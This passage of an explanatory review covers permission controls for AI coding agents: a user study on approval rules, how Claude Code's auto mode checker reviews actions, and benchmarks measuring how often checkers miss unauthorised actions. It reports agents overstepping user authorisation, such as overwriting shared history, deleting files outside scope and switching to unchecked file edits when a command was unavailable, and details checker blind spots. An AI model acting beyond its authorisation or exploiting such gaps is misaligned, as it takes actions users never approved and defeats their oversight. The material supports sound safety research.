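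Yan could not determine why participants with rules approved so much more when asked. Part of the reason could be that "never" rules had already blocked the most objectionable actions, so participants weren't asked about them. That can't explain the whole gap, because this group let through more overreach even counting those automatic blocks.

One can reasonably object to counting these approvals as failures, because someone who approves $12 of travel insurance has authorised it, whatever the original task said. All 31 participants with rules who received a prompt about a call to confirm a flight approved it. But many approvals contradicted what the same people had said they wanted. Yan had asked participants beforehand about examples of these actions, and when they had answered "never" to an example and later received a prompt for the matching action, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

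Participants in the model-review group saw fewer prompts but were no better at refusing overreach. The model sent them all seven overreach actions, so most of the prompts they received should have been refused. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than participants who answered all 18 prompts. The simulated day lasted 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue, so the result mainly indicates that sorting the prompts was not enough to make people recognise overreach.

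Yan's four categories were coarse, which may be why so many people chose "ask". The spending category covered both the airport ride that the task required and the lounge pass that it didn't, so "allow" permitted too much and "never" blocked necessary work. Coarseness doesn't explain every case, though. For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", even though all such actions in the study were overreach and "never" would have blocked no necessary work. Participants couldn't have known this in advance. The study compared coarse rules with other methods, so it doesn't show how people would use finer ones.

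Plain-language categories must also be matched to tools. Yan built a separate system in which a model does this using each tool's description. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have covered and blocked 4% of those it should not have. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the failures to block from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

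### How auto mode checks an action

Using a model as the reviewer avoids most of these questions. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the original version worked.

1. Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do actions covered by a user's narrow rules.
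2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a checking model. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a second stage reasons about what the first flagged.
4. If the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

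On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The checker found something that resembled approval but did not confirm that it covered an action with such wide effects. Anthropic tried changing the checker's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

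Other tests of auto mode give very different error rates.

| Harmful or unauthorised actions | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the checker reviewed | 70.3% |
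| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% |

The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine work on servers and code, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open exactly what the agent may touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of them were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not check. Auto mode checked the other 160 actions. It let through 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

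The tests used different actions and different versions of auto mode, so changes to the product may explain part of the variation. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the checker does well when a command is plainly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on the command's target. The exemption for project files has a similar flaw. It covers both harmless edits and edits that have the same effect as a dangerous command. Ji and colleagues found that agents often turned to such edits when the usual command was unavailable.

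### Stating what the user authorised

A checker can't enforce a limit that nobody has stated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated how far unstated limits explain checkers' errors. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the AmPermBench tasks and recorded every decision by each product's checker. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. The checkers blocked unauthorised actions at about the same rate as authorised ones, so there was no statistical evidence that they could tell the two apart.

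Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The benchmark permitted deleting only that user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. High miss rates on such cases partly reflect how the benchmark defines a correct answer, and a careful human reviewer with the same information could have made the same mistakes.

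Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request. In the example, the statement allowed deletion only of files in the development area that belonged to a named person and a named part of the software. The checkers judged the recorded actions again, with and without the statement.

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
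|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the added facts split a group that contained both acceptable and unacceptable actions. Only the drop in Codex's false alarms was small enough that it could be due to chance. The checkers' answers also varied between repetitions. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 unauthorised actions on different occasions when given the original requests.

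Using a more capable model as the checker helped much less. Codex missed 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

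Giving the checker more information about the targets helped only when the scope was stated explicitly. Without a stated scope, the average miss rate for nine models on the same test was 58% when the checker received only the requests and commands, and 62% when it also received the results of earlier tool calls. With the scope stated, the rate was 9% without those results and 2% with them. The results matter because a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search.

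Auto mode withholds tool results from its checker to keep injected instructions out, but this also removes facts that a fine-grained rule may depend on. Yang and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could use the extra information to mislead a checker.

A stated limit can also fail because the checker weighs it against other considerations. Codex's checker gives each action separate ratings for authorisation and risk. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations in most of these cases described the effects as small or reversible.

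The agents themselves made better use of the statements. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each product, no agent proposed an unauthorised action, and the finer limit led to more completed work. The share of tasks left in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. But the researchers had derived each statement from the benchmark's answers, so it was always complete and correct. Users may leave things out or make mistakes, and the study did not measure how much effort the statements would take to write.

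### Fine rules without more questions

The fineness of a policy and the number of questions it puts to a person are separate choices.

| | Few questions | Many questions |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Allow any Python command | Ask before any purchase |
| Fine | Delete only one person's files for one project | Ask about each command separately |

Asking about each command allows very fine decisions in principle, because the user can answer every prompt differently. In practice, a user who approves nearly everything is applying a coarse policy. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and one near the end is clearly harmful. Going by the testers' results, a user who has to answer a prompt for every call has roughly a 5% chance of catching the harmful one. If rules settle 95 of the harmless calls and leave five prompts, including one for the harmful call, the chance is about 17%. If a rule refuses the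 harmful call, the user doesn't need to catch it.

Asking people fewer questions is not enough to make agents safer either. Yan's standing rules cut prompts by 39% but allowed more overreach, and the broad shell rules that many Claude Code users write remove prompts by permitting almost anything. Finer permissions make use safer when the added distinctions decide cases correctly in advance, but not when they only produce more requests for approval.

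Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes finer distinctions while interrupting the user less. Its rules apply to the files a command touches, however the command is written. It prompts the user before an agent opens a sensitive location, such as one that holds secret keys. All file changes stay provisional until the user accepts them at the end, and the agent can inspect and undo the effects of each command. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes left by the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed the user less often with it. This approach works because most file changes are reversible, whereas emails and payments usually are not. *Shall We Approve?*, a related proposal, also depends on being able to undo a command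 after reviewing its effects.

Many practitioners want finer controls for this reason. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% of respondents asked for them, and one wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid watching them constantly. But someone still has to supply the limits, and a model that generates a policy from the user's request, as Sapien's does, can't include limits the request doesn't contain. Most of the violations in Yang and colleagues' test were of unstated limits based on a file's owner, the part of the software it belonged to or the environment it was in. An organisation could state such rules once for all its agents, but would then have to keep them up to date.

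Systems could also build rules from the answers people already give. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments, which is narrower than "always allow". Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to one recipient, an agent could propose a rule for that recipient and ask the user to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of clearly dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so a system that learned from those answers would have turned the mistakes into standing permissions.
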